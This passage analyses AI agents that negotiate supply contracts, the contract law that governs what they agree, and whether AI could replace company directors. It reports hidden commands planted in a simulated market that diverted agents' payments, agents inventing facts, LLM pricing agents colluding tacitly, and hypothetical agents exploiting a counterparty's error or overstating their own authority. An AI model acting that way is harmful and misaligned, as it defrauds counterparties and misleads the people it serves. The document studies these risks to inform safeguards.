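An AI can also lose the advantage of having many suppliers by accepting the first one that answers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft where AI agents for up to 100 customers dealt with AI agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever accepted the third. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the customers'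 total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting. For the furniture maker, a rival quote of $80 is useless if its AI has already signed at $90. A rule that forbids acceptance before a set hour, or before five quotes have arrived, would prevent much of this.

Weak models can also bargain for too long. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the 30-round limit ended the conversation.

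### Trading price against delivery and warranty

Supply contracts contain more than a price, and changing the other terms can increase the gain the two sides share. Suppose the $100 and $70 limits are for slow delivery with a long warranty. Fast delivery would be worth an extra $6 a bundle to the furniture maker and would cost the supplier an extra $2. The long warranty is worth only $1 to the furniture maker but costs the supplier $4. If they swap the long warranty for fast delivery, the furniture maker's limit rises to $105 and the supplier's falls to $68. They now have $37 to share instead of $30. The Nash price is $86.50, and each side gains $18.50 instead of $15. An AI instructed only to minimise the price would miss this extra gain.

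The firm's AI might miss a good trade even with better instructions. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce had AI agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and trade-in value. In some negotiations, they gave one side a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The informed agents usually identified these priorities correctly in their written reasoning but failed to profit from them. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer did better and the seller did worse, because the seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. The final price followed the first price mentioned much more closely than the agents' priorities.

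Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents name something to concede and something to demand before each offer, but the agreements became no more efficient. The main experiment used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with a repeat on DeepSeek-R1, and today's best models are much stronger. Still, the furniture maker doesn't need a language model to find the best trades. If it puts a dollar value on each term, ordinary software can search thousands of packages for them, and the AI can then propose them.

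### Checking, signing and keeping a record

Before signing, the AI has to compare the deal with its mandate, and weaker models do this unreliably. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the share of deals over budget ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for a small Qwen model. All of the violations came from buyers whose budgets were below the retail price. In one case, retold in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer's agent with a $500 budget agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest.

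A few lines of ordinary code can reject any contract above $100 a bundle. Liang and Xu regard an automatic check of this kind as essential for weaker models, and it takes so little effort to add that there's hardly a reason to leave it out for strong ones. But it catches only the problems the company thought to check for. A contract at $84 a bundle would pass even if it let the supplier raise the price after a month, or if its warranty excluded rust.

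The written contract may also differ from what the two AIs agreed. Liang and Xu used another language model to extract the final terms from each conversation. In four cases, GPT-4o-mini had entered the unit price instead of the total payment. If that happened to the steel order, the contract would state a total of $85 instead of $425,000, and would pass any check for excessive prices. Both sides should therefore confirm the quantity, unit price and total in a fixed form before either AI signs. Contract law determines whether the AI's signature then binds the furniture maker.

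The company could also have a person approve each deal, which people seem to like. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites a study of more than 200 people. The participants preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, even though they got better results when the AI negotiated for them.

Finally, the AI should log the mandate, every offer, the model's version and the signed terms. If the log contains the $100 limit, the company has to guard the log as closely as it guarded the negotiation. The company should also be somewhat suspicious of the AI's explanations in the log. The car-sale agents accurately described what their opponents wanted but made offers that didn't use this information, so a manager who read only their reasoning would have thought they were bargaining well.

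### Bluffs, false credentials and planted instructions

In the steel example, an imaginary rival offer of $80 lowers the price as much as a real one if the supplier believes it. An AI that only has to minimise the price therefore has a reason to invent such an offer. *LLM Rationalis?*, a comparison of human negotiators with four language models, records occasional deceptive tactics by the models. Language models also invent things with no such reason. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for its slow reply and falsely said it had been busy moving house. This was harmless, but a made-up quote in a negotiation over $425,000 could expose the company to a claim of fraud. The mandate should forbid the AI to mention any rival offer that it can't attach to the log.

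The AI will also face deception from the other side. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses in their simulated market advertise false awards, fabricated reviews, scare stories about competitors, or hidden commands telling customers' agents to choose them. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable, and hidden commands often diverted all of their payments to the cheating business. Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly resisted but followed some of the stronger commands. Resistance to false awards is therefore weak evidence that an AI will resist hidden commands, so a company should test for both.

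### What a stronger model is worth

In a hidden experiment within Project Deal, Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned sellers an average of $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers an average of $2.45. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while in another run Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

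The employees with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, while those with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers think they need the better one, but the random assignment makes the price gap hard to dismiss. The furniture maker could easily miss such a gap too, because a manager who had authorised $100 would see $90 as a success without knowing that a better model would have got $85.

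Zhu and colleagues found that weak AI models lost more money as sellers than as buyers. When weak models sold to DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models in the study, they received 7% to 14% less for the same goods than DeepSeek-R1 did when it sold to a copy of itself. When they bought from DeepSeek-R1, they paid 1% to 2% more than the copy did.

Liang and Xu found that stronger models captured 98.9% of the possible joint gain, against 91.0% for the weakest tier, but how the buyer and seller split it depended heavily on which company had made the model. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% when it sold to the best models of the other two. A company might therefore want one model for buying steel and another for selling chairs. It would also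 want to know whether its supplier's AI runs on the same provider's model, which is partly a question of who controls that model.

*LLM Rationalis?* also reports that better models were no better at negotiating, and that all four language models it tested bargained towards the extremes of the possible range whatever their leverage. But in *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark based on business-school negotiation cases, the strongest AI agents did as well as MBA students. The two studies used different models and tasks, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that results in this field can change with the choice of model and the software around it. The evidence that better models have an advantage looks stronger to me than the evidence against, but the size of that advantage could be very different for steel contracts.

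### When the suppliers' AIs stop competing

The rival offer of $80 helps only if the rival is really competing. Suppose that two steel suppliers, each with costs of $70, let AI agents set their quotes every week. If both quote $100 and share the orders, each earns an average of $15 on every bundle sold in the market. A supplier that undercuts slightly wins all of the orders and earns almost $30 a bundle, but only for a week, because the other then cuts its own price and both earn nothing from then on. Let *d* be the weight that each AI gives to next week's profit compared with this week's. Keeping the price at $100 pays when:

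15/(1 − *d*) ≥ 30, which means *d* ≥ 0.5

The two AIs can keep prices high without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it may escape competition law, which is mainly concerned with agreements between people. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) explains that collusion depends on how each agent would respond if the other undercut it, so high prices alone don't prove it. The paper also lists several experiments in which pricing agents built on language models kept prices above the competitive level.

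How stable this collusion is depends on the agents' instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with default instructions colluded only loosely. After software repeatedly revised their instructions, they held prices steady, even in new market conditions. But in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an agent instructed to maximise immediate profit undercut a patient agent with *d* set at 0.95, as the formula predicts for an agent with *d* = 0. Differences in the data available to the agents also weakened collusion. The furniture maker is probably safest with suppliers whose AIs differ in their settings and information.

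Sellers can also collude against a buyer's AI without fixing prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) discusses "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the same weaknesses in shopping agents. The habit of accepting the first proposal would be an obvious weakness to target.

The furniture maker's own AI could break the law too, if it discussed prices with the AIs of other furniture makers. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classifies messages between competing AI sellers as collusion when they coordinate retail prices or divide up customers, and as neutral when they arrange joint purchases from suppliers. This classification is adequate for research, but a company that adopted it as policy would run a legal risk, because competition law can also forbid buyers to agree on the most they will pay.

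### Walmart's small suppliers

Companies already use automated negotiators, mostly for contracts too small to justify a human buyer's time. The best-known case is Walmart, which uses software from Pactum. According to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, the software negotiated smaller contracts for equipment that Walmart uses rather than sells, and closed deals in days instead of weeks. Pactum says it bargained with 2,000 suppliers at once and saved an average of 3%. About 75% of suppliers reportedly preferred the chatbot to a human, and Pactum puts the figure at 82% for a campaign on payment terms that it described later.

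In an interview with Fortune (2021), Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand claimed that large customers such as Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each supplier deal. Pactum now reports that more than 50 large customers use its system, which covers $55 billion of their spending. Pactum says one of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 automated negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%.

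All the savings figures come from the company that sells the software. Even if they are accurate, they don't show that AI bargains better than people do. Procurement Magazine (2026) notes that most suppliers never negotiate with a large buyer, because the buyer's staff don't have time. If Walmart would otherwise have renewed a contract unchanged, a 3% saving shows the benefit of negotiating at all. The magazine acknowledges that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgement.

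These systems also have narrow mandates. Pactum's *Capture savings* describes agents that settle terms within limits the customer sets. That is much closer to the furniture maker's arrangement for one steel order than to an AI deciding which suppliers the company should depend on.

### From simulated bargaining to real contracts

Most of the experiments leave out what makes a supply contract difficult. Liang and Xu gave neither side an alternative if talks failed, told both exactly how to calculate their profits, and deliberately left out the approval systems a real company would use. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) points out that many studies test only a single price or a short exchange. The tournament had no repeat dealings. Project Deal involved real goods, but the traders were colleagues with no wish to harm one another, and their employer gave each of them $100 to trade with.

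None of these experiments tested how well the parties carried out a contract after signing it. If an AI bargains the steel supplier down to $71, the supplier may then send its best tubing to other customers or deliver late when orders are heavy. Human buyers know this and sometimes deliberately accept a higher price than they could get. An AI judged only on the signed price would learn to push for the lowest price every time.

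The failures seen in simulations probably carry over to real negotiations better than the numbers do. If a model reveals its budget to a polite stranger in a simulation, a company has good reason to expect it to do the same with a supplier who is trying to find it out. But a clean record against simulated sellers is weak evidence of how the model would do against a supplier with a year to look for weaknesses. I also wouldn't expect a 2% overpayment on laptops and houses to predict the overpayment on steel. A company with thousands of small suppliers could learn more by randomly assigning them to its AI or its human buyers, then comparing what it paid, what arrived and which suppliers were still willing to sell to it two years later.

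## When a contract made by the AI binds the company

When the furniture maker's AI accepts an offer of steel, the only physical event is one computer sending a message to another. For there to be a contract, the law has to treat that message as a promise by the furniture maker. This is easy with a human buyer, who means to make a promise and has been given the power to make it by the company. With an AI on each side, it's possible that nobody at either company knows about the contract until the steel is delivered.

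Under the "objective theory" of contract, courts judge agreement by what a party's words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person, not by what the party privately intended. The American judge Learned Hand wrote that a party would stay bound by the usual meaning of its words even if twenty bishops proved that it had meant something else. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract* (Linarelli, 2019) quotes this passage to show how little contract law depends on mental states. A computer's message can therefore be a valid acceptance, but the objective theory doesn't determine whose acceptance it is.

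### Tool, legal agent or party

The simplest approach is to treat the AI as a tool, so that whatever it sends is the company's own act. US law mostly does this. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Section 14, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms.

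An electronic agent is not an agent in the legal sense. UETA's official comments describe it as a tool without a will of its own, and they find the intention that a contract needs in the "programming and use of the machine". The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out that the programmer and the user may want different things. If a model provider has built its purchasing AI to favour certain steel mills, the programming reflects the provider's intention and the use reflects the furniture maker's. UETA leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law. A federal statute, E-SIGN, recognises contracts made by electronic agents as long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but this leaves open when an AI's action is attributable to the company.

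The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template it adopted in July 2024 for countries to enact. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing messages to one of them. If they haven't agreed on one, a message is attributed to whoever used the system to send messages, even if the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's (2025) guide to the law suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. On all of these points, the steel order belongs to the furniture maker, not its model provider.

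Another approach is to treat the AI as a legal agent, like the purchasing manager. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of US case law, rejects this because principals and agents must both be persons, and a computer program isn't one. Under the Restatement, a malfunctioning program has the same consequences for its user as any other malfunctioning instrument. Samir Chopra and Laurence White disagreed in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They argued that the tool approach is too hard on users because it makes them responsible for all of the software's erratic behavior, whereas agency law already has rules for an assistant who exceeds instructions. The legal scholar Lauren Henry Scholz, whom Linarelli cites, has suggested that algorithms can work as though they were agents for the people who use them.

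A supplier dealing with an AI would lose one safeguard of agency law, though. If a purchasing manager signs without authority and the company isn't bound by the contract, the supplier can usually sue the manager for claiming to have authority. An AI isn't a legal person and can't be sued, so a supplier that lost its claim against the company would have nobody else to sue. Suppliers might start to demand a human signature on every order.

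Linarelli himself goes further, arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI could itself be a party to a contract. He compares the objective theory to the Turing test, which a machine passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's, regardless of what happens inside it. But he concedes that contract law may be unable to settle whether the AI is a legal person. For the furniture maker, this approach would also defeat the purpose of having an agent, because the AI would be the one buying the steel and the company would then have to buy it from its own software.

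The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill combines two of these approaches. Under the bill, the AIC is the party to the contract and the AI managing it "is an agent of the AIC", which would override the Restatement's position for AICs only.

### An AI with a $1 million limit signs for $3 million

Suppose the furniture maker's chief executive allows the AI to sign steel contracts worth up to $1 million. The AI then signs one for $3 million, ordering 37,500 bundles at $80 each, when the company normally buys 5,000.

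If the AI counts as a legal agent, a court would first look for actual authority, the power the company really gave it. The AI had none for this order. It wouldn't matter that the AI had calculated that steel prices were about to rise and that the chief executive would be pleased, because the limit was explicit.

The supplier would then argue apparent authority, which depends on what the company led it to believe. If the furniture maker had written to its suppliers that "our AI now handles all our steel buying", a supplier could reasonably take this to cover a big order. Its argument would be stronger if the company had paid for a $2 million order in the spring without complaint. If the company had told the supplier about the $1 million limit, the argument would fail. A limit that the company keeps to itself gives it little protection, but a buyer may not want to reveal how much its AI can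 spend, because that could weaken its bargaining position. The company can disclose a ceiling on the total value of any order and still hide the most it would pay per bundle.

If the AI is only a tool, the question of its authority doesn't arise. The company itself has sent an order for $3 million, and the limit is a setting on its own machine. The result is usually the same as if the AI were an agent, because a supplier who knew about the limit couldn't reasonably believe the company had agreed to the order.

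The two approaches give different results when the AI describes its own powers. Suppose the supplier asks the AI whether it may sign for so much, and it wrongly replies that its limit is $5 million. A human agent can't normally create apparent authority by overstating their own powers, because the supplier's belief has to come from something the principal said or did. But if the AI is a tool, its reply is a statement by the company.

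The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) gives the supplier some support. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on that page. The tribunal saw no reason for a customer to trust one part of the website more than another, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

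The Air Canada decision is a weak precedent for a $3 million steel contract. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and it held the airline liable for a careless false statement, not for breaking a contract. The airline might have had a defence in its terms of carriage, but it never produced the relevant ones. Judges would also probably expect a steel company to do more checking than a grieving traveller.

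The furniture maker can still plead mistake even if the contract appears to bind it. An error by its own AI usually isn't enough to escape the contract. The furniture maker also has to show that the supplier knew, or in some legal systems should have known, that something was wrong. UNCITRAL's Article 8, an optional provision, sets a similar test for unexpected actions by automated systems. The supplier can't rely on the order if the furniture maker couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the furniture maker didn't expect it.

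The details of the order matter more here than its total. A new supplier might think that a customer ordering 37,500 bundles at a normal price was stocking up. A supplier that had sold the company 5,000 bundles every spring for ten years would have more reason to ask whether the order was a mistake. If the AI had instead ordered the usual 5,000 bundles at $600 each, the contract would also come to $3 million, but hardly any supplier could believe that the buyer meant to pay that price.

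*Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* gives smaller examples, including one in which an AI told to buy two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food orders 101 two-packs. The pet shop would struggle to claim that it noticed nothing odd, but it might not have to if no person there saw the order.

The furniture maker can also lose its defences by being slow to object. If its staff discover the $3 million contract, accept the first delivery and start making chairs, a court would probably find that the company had ratified the contract, which means approving afterwards what the AI had no authority to do.

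### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

The rules on mistake depend on what the other side knew, which is hard to establish when the other side contracts through software. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute about cryptocurrency.

Quoine ran an exchange where traders could swap ether for bitcoin. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to its pricing program, which did roughly 98% of the exchange's market-making. The program lost its connection to outside markets, and offers on the exchange dwindled. Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

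That price came from a program belonging to B2C2, another trading company. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that the program would still have a price to use if the market ran out of orders. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

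Quoine argued that its customers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about, since nobody would willingly pay 250 times the market price. Most of the judges disagreed, so the trades stood. No human on either side had known about the trades at the time, so the judges examined what B2C2's programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They looked for evidence that he expected only a mistaken person to accept his price and meant to profit from that mistake. The trial judge had found that the programmer mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and the appeal judges accepted this. They also thought that the customers' real mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which is not a mistake about the terms of a contract.

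One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to the Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have let a court set aside a contract if the problem would be obvious to a reasonable person.

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. B2C2's programmer had chosen the number 10, so it made sense to find out why. Nobody chooses a language model's prices in that way. Suppose the supplier's AI accepts the order at $600 a bundle. The engineers who trained the model didn't know of the furniture maker, and the supplier's sales manager typed "get the best price you can" and took no further part. None of them knew of a mistake or planned to exploit one, so on a literal reading of the majority's test the supplier keeps the money.

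That would be true even if the supplier's AI had written in its notes that $600 was obviously an error and that it should accept before anyone noticed. If an employee had done the same, the supplier would probably lose the contract. Mance's approach avoids this odd result, because a reasonable person would have spotted the error whether or not the software detected it.

The majority's approach has some merit on an exchange, where traders have agreed to let their programs deal without a last look and some will have resold what they bought within seconds. If judges could reopen any trade with a strange price, nobody could rely on a completed one. This argument is much less persuasive for a steel order between two companies that could have telephoned each other.

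UNCITRAL considered a general rule for determining a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation, but dropped the idea and left the matter to judges. *Law at the Speed of AI*, from November 2026, still cites two decisions from 2024, the Air Canada case and *Mobley v Workday*, on the responsibility of businesses that deploy AI agents. In *Mobley*, a federal court in California let a claim go ahead on the basis that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. The alleged agent was the vendor, not the program, so the ruling is consistent with the Restatement.

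### Delaware's presumptions about what an AI knows and intends

Section 81-103 of Delaware's draft presumes that an AIC and its AI know any fact that the AI "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the AI intended everything it did and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen.

This would resolve the case of the $600 order if the supplier were an AIC. Its AI could easily have worked out that the price was wrong, so the law would presume that the AIC knew, and the furniture maker could plead mistake without looking for a programmer. An AIC also couldn't gain an advantage by keeping its human owner ignorant. The presumption of intent solves a smaller problem. Under the bill, signing a document requires a "present intent" to adopt it, which would otherwise be hard to prove for software.

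But "can derive" is too broad. A language model has learned from much of the public internet and could work out many facts that it never considers during a negotiation. Courts don't assume that a human purchasing manager has worked out everything that follows from the books in the office. Suppose an AIC buys tubing from a mill that lies about its strength. To win a claim for fraud, a buyer normally has to show that it relied on the lie. The mill could reply that the AI had learned enough metallurgy to see that the claim was impossible, so the AIC is presumed to have known the truth. The rule seems designed to protect people who deal with AICs, but here it would protect a dishonest supplier. It would also give companies a reason to choose a worse model, because an AIC with a better one would be presumed to know more.

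The presumption of intent overreaches in a different way. Lawyers ordinarily use foreseeable harm to decide whether someone was careless, and require more to show intent. Suppose an AIC's software makes up a delivery date, as language models sometimes do. A prudent person would foresee that the customer might rely on the date, so the AI is presumed to have intended that reliance. If it could also have derived the true date from the production schedule, it is presumed to have known that its date was false, and an ordinary software error then looks much like fraud.

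How much damage this does depends on whether an AIC can rebut the presumptions. The word "presumed" suggests that it can, but the same section also counts these facts among those that a person is "deemed to know", which usually rules out contrary evidence. The bill doesn't specify what evidence would be enough, such as a log showing that the AI never looked the fact up. A narrower rule could presume that the AI knew what was in its own records of the deal and whatever a competent human buyer would have concluded from them, and this would still cover the $600 order.

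The draft also treats outsiders as knowing everything in an AIC's public filings, and the contents of its operating agreement if they have received a copy. An AIC has power to act only within its stated purpose, so if a mill sold steel to an AIC set up to publish audiobooks, the contract might be open to challenge. Most modern company law has abandoned such rules because they harmed honest traders who hadn't read the filings.

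A $1 million signing limit would have to go in the operating agreement, because the bill lists what an AIC's certificate of formation must contain and forbids anything else. The only exception would be if the owner could somehow fit the limit into the certificate's statement of purpose. A supplier who had never received the operating agreement could rely on the certificate, which must state that an AI conducts the company's business, so the $3 million order would probably bind the AIC. If the owner had emailed the agreement to the supplier, the supplier would be deemed to know the limit even if nobody had opened the attachment.

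### What an activity log can prove

Delaware's draft requires the AI to document every action in a signed record. If the record shows that a $1 million limit was in force when the AI signed a $3 million contract, it is strong evidence that the AI lacked actual authority. The supplier never saw the record, so it is weak evidence about apparent authority, and a court would learn more about that from the emails the company sent to the supplier.

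A software log can make it look as if an AI had actual authority when it didn't. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a "legal attribution gap" between technical permission and legal authority. Today's protocols can show that a system authorised an AI to act, but not whether somebody validly granted it legal authority. Suppose the AI signed for $3 million because the purchasing manager had raised its limit the evening before. The log would show a valid password, a valid change of setting and an order within the new limit. But the manager could only sign for $500,000, and people can't give away more authority than they have. To discover this, a court would need the board's resolutions and the chief executive's delegations, which a software log is unlikely to include.

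The company that benefits from a log usually also keeps it, so the supplier may suspect that someone has edited it. To address this, the company can send a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry to the supplier or an independent record-keeper as the entry is made. If anyone later changes the entry, it will no longer match its fingerprint. A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the entry, but not that it was accurate in the first place. UNCITRAL's guide adds that an outside provider may hold information about how a system operates and may lawfully refuse to disclose it to the parties.

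Companies also need to keep logs for as long as either party can sue over the contract. Participants in Delaware's proposed trial would have to keep their records for at least two years after leaving it. US sales law generally gives a buyer or seller four years to sue for breach of contract, so a company could lawfully delete the evidence while a claim was still possible.

The hardest case is a safeguard that fails without anyone noticing. Suppose the program that blocks orders above $1 million crashes, and the signing system treats the lack of a response as approval. For three weeks the AI places large orders, and the accounts department pays the invoices. Under the tool approach, all of these orders are the company's own. Under the agency approach, the AI still has no actual authority, but each payment gives suppliers more reason to believe that it does. The company is also unlikely to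 succeed in pleading mistake, since the suppliers have no way of knowing that the program has crashed. The log may even hurt the company's case by showing that anyone who looked could have found the fault. Quoine's forgotten update also went unnoticed for days, and the Singapore Court of Appeal observed that a mistaken party's carelessness can count against it when judges decide whether fairness requires undoing a contract.

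The furniture maker could avoid much of this by agreeing with suppliers in advance that an order above $1 million counts only if it carries a code from a separate approval system. If that system crashed, the order would have no code, and the supplier would know that it had no contract. UNCITRAL's Article 7 would give effect to a procedure like this. UETA's section 10 is narrower. It sometimes lets a party escape an error if that party followed an agreed security procedure and the other side didn't, but would have caught the error by doing so. The proposal for an Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans would own and AIs would run, relies on a digital certificate, while Delaware's draft relies on mandatory disclosures to counterparties. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers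 draft terms for businesses that contract through automated systems, though the European Law Institute had not approved them as of late May.

An agreement made in advance can also work against the company. A supplier's standard terms may make anything sent from a customer's account binding on the customer. If a furniture maker or its AI clicked "accept" on such a clause, the company would give up most of its arguments about the $1 million limit before the AI placed its first order.

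## Whether an AI could replace directors and executives

The furniture maker's chief executive, whom the board appointed and can dismiss, sets the AI's $1 million signing limit. An AI that replaced both the chief executive and the board would set its own limits. Directors also do more than make decisions, and some of their work depends on who does it. People who favour replacing them with AI usually compare only the decisions each would make, and point out that software can read more than a director can and doesn't get tired in long meetings.

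### What a board does

An AI is well suited to choosing a strategy. If the furniture maker is considering a second factory, its AI can read every market report, test the plan against hundreds of possible steel prices, and write the strongest case against its own recommendation. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment in which researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton had human groups and a "board" of AI agents discuss the same business case. Stern, a columnist for the magazine *Director*, says there were six boards of human executives and one of chatbots. Evaluators scored the AI board far higher on the quality of its decisions, its plans for carrying them out and its use of evidence. The human boards lost focus and overlooked data. But nobody carried out the decisions, so the experiment can't show which board would have made more money.

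Cambridge Judge Business School describes an earlier simulation, from 2024, in which 344 people played a scored game about running a company. The AI beat the best human players on most measures, but the game's virtual board fired it sooner because it handled sudden shocks badly. Today's models are much stronger, so this is weak evidence about them. Their handling of shocks is still worth testing, because a good planning department could do much of a board's thinking in an ordinary year, but in a bad year it helps to have a director who has closed a factory before and remembers things about it that nobody wrote down.

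An AI could help hire a chief executive by comparing candidates' results over many years and ignoring their personal ties to the chairman. Removing a chief executive is harder, because chief executives control much of what a board sees, and an AI can't really fire someone who can edit its instructions. Human directors can meet without the chief executive, and a worried finance manager can speak to one of them privately. Staff may be less frank with an AI if they expect everything they type to be logged. If the chief executive is also an AI, dismissal means installing a different model, which is quick but may not change much if the new model has the same faults.

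An AI's capacity would help most with monitoring. A board might meet eight times a year and read summaries that management wrote, while an AI could check every invoice against deliveries each night. However, monitoring works best when the monitor's mistakes have different causes from the manager's. If an AI buys a company's steel and a copy of it audits the purchases, the copy will tend to miss the same mistakes.

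Boards also settle conflicts of interest. Suppose the company is buying steel from a mill owned by the chief executive's sister. Delaware courts give weight to approval by directors with no ties to either of them, and judges look at friendships, debts and past deals to see whether the directors qualify. An AI has no friendships to examine, but a judge would have to ask who trained it, who wrote its instructions, and whether the mill uses the same model provider. The AI could judge the steel contract fairly well by comparing its price with a hundred others. It would have more trouble with a merger or the chief executive's pay, which have no clear market price, so the law relies on somebody's disinterested judgement.

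Finally, directors answer to owners and courts. Shareholders can vote a director out, and a court can question one under oath, order damages or, in the United Kingdom, ban the director from running companies for up to 15 years. An AI could answer shareholders' questions at any hour and produce a complete record of its work. A court could also order a company to stop using an AI, which would protect people from its next mistake. But while the threat of a similar ban would make human directors more careful in advance, it would affect an AI only if training had made the AI respond to such threats.

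### Who may be a director

Like Delaware, California and Nevada require directors to be human, as *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC* explains, and Nevada also requires them to be at least 18. These rules exclude other companies as well as software from serving as directors.

Delaware's corporate statute requires directors to be natural persons, but it may contain a way around this rule. A corporation's charter can give the board's powers to some other "person or persons", and that clause doesn't specify natural persons. An AI isn't a legal person, but a limited liability company is, so a charter might try to give the powers to an LLC run by an AI. A court would probably be reluctant to allow this, because the rule requiring human directors would then have little effect.

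The law professors Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson want to abolish the restriction for a different reason. They propose that specialised firms called Board Service Providers should be able to serve as a company's whole board (summarised in Oxford Law Blogs, 2017). Such a firm could let an AI do most of the work, though Bainbridge and Henderson weren't writing about AI. The firm would be easier to hold to account than an AI director, because it would have assets to pay damages and other clients to lose.

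British law is closer to allowing this. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), a company needs at least one human director, but its other directors can be any legal person. A company that relies on an AI can therefore be a director, although the AI itself can't. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule, section 156A, which would require every director to be human, with power to make exceptions. More than eight years later, the Law Society of Scotland was still saying that the government expected to bring the restrictions into force soon.

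German stock corporations have two boards. A management board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints its members, monitors them and can remove them for good cause. The German Stock Corporation Act requires every member of either board to be a natural person with full legal capacity, and nobody can normally sit on both. In companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, representatives elected by workers hold half of the supervisory board's seats. Replacing the management board with an AI would remove only executives, while replacing the supervisory board in these companies would also remove the workers' representatives.

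### How much a board may hand over

All of these laws restrict who can hold the office of director more tightly than who makes the decisions. Most boards already leave nearly all decisions to executives. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder argued that the directors of DSC Communications had abdicated their duties, because the chief executive could claim a large payout if they unreasonably interfered with his work. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument. Directors can't give away their duties, but they can make a business decision that makes it expensive to overrule someone later.

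By that standard, the furniture maker's board could let an AI run the daily business, even under a costly long-term contract with a model provider. Its position would be much weaker if it couldn't overrule the AI or turn it off. Some decisions have to stay with the full board in any case. A Delaware board can't let a committee of its own members recommend a merger to shareholders, so it could hardly let an AI do so.

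The board must also keep supervising after it delegates. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Delaware treats a failure to make any good-faith effort at oversight as disloyalty, so a charter can't exempt directors from paying damages for it. Directors who appointed an AI manager and never arranged to hear about its errors would run the same risk. After a single trader's hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, an English court likewise held that the bank's directors could delegate but still had to supervise.

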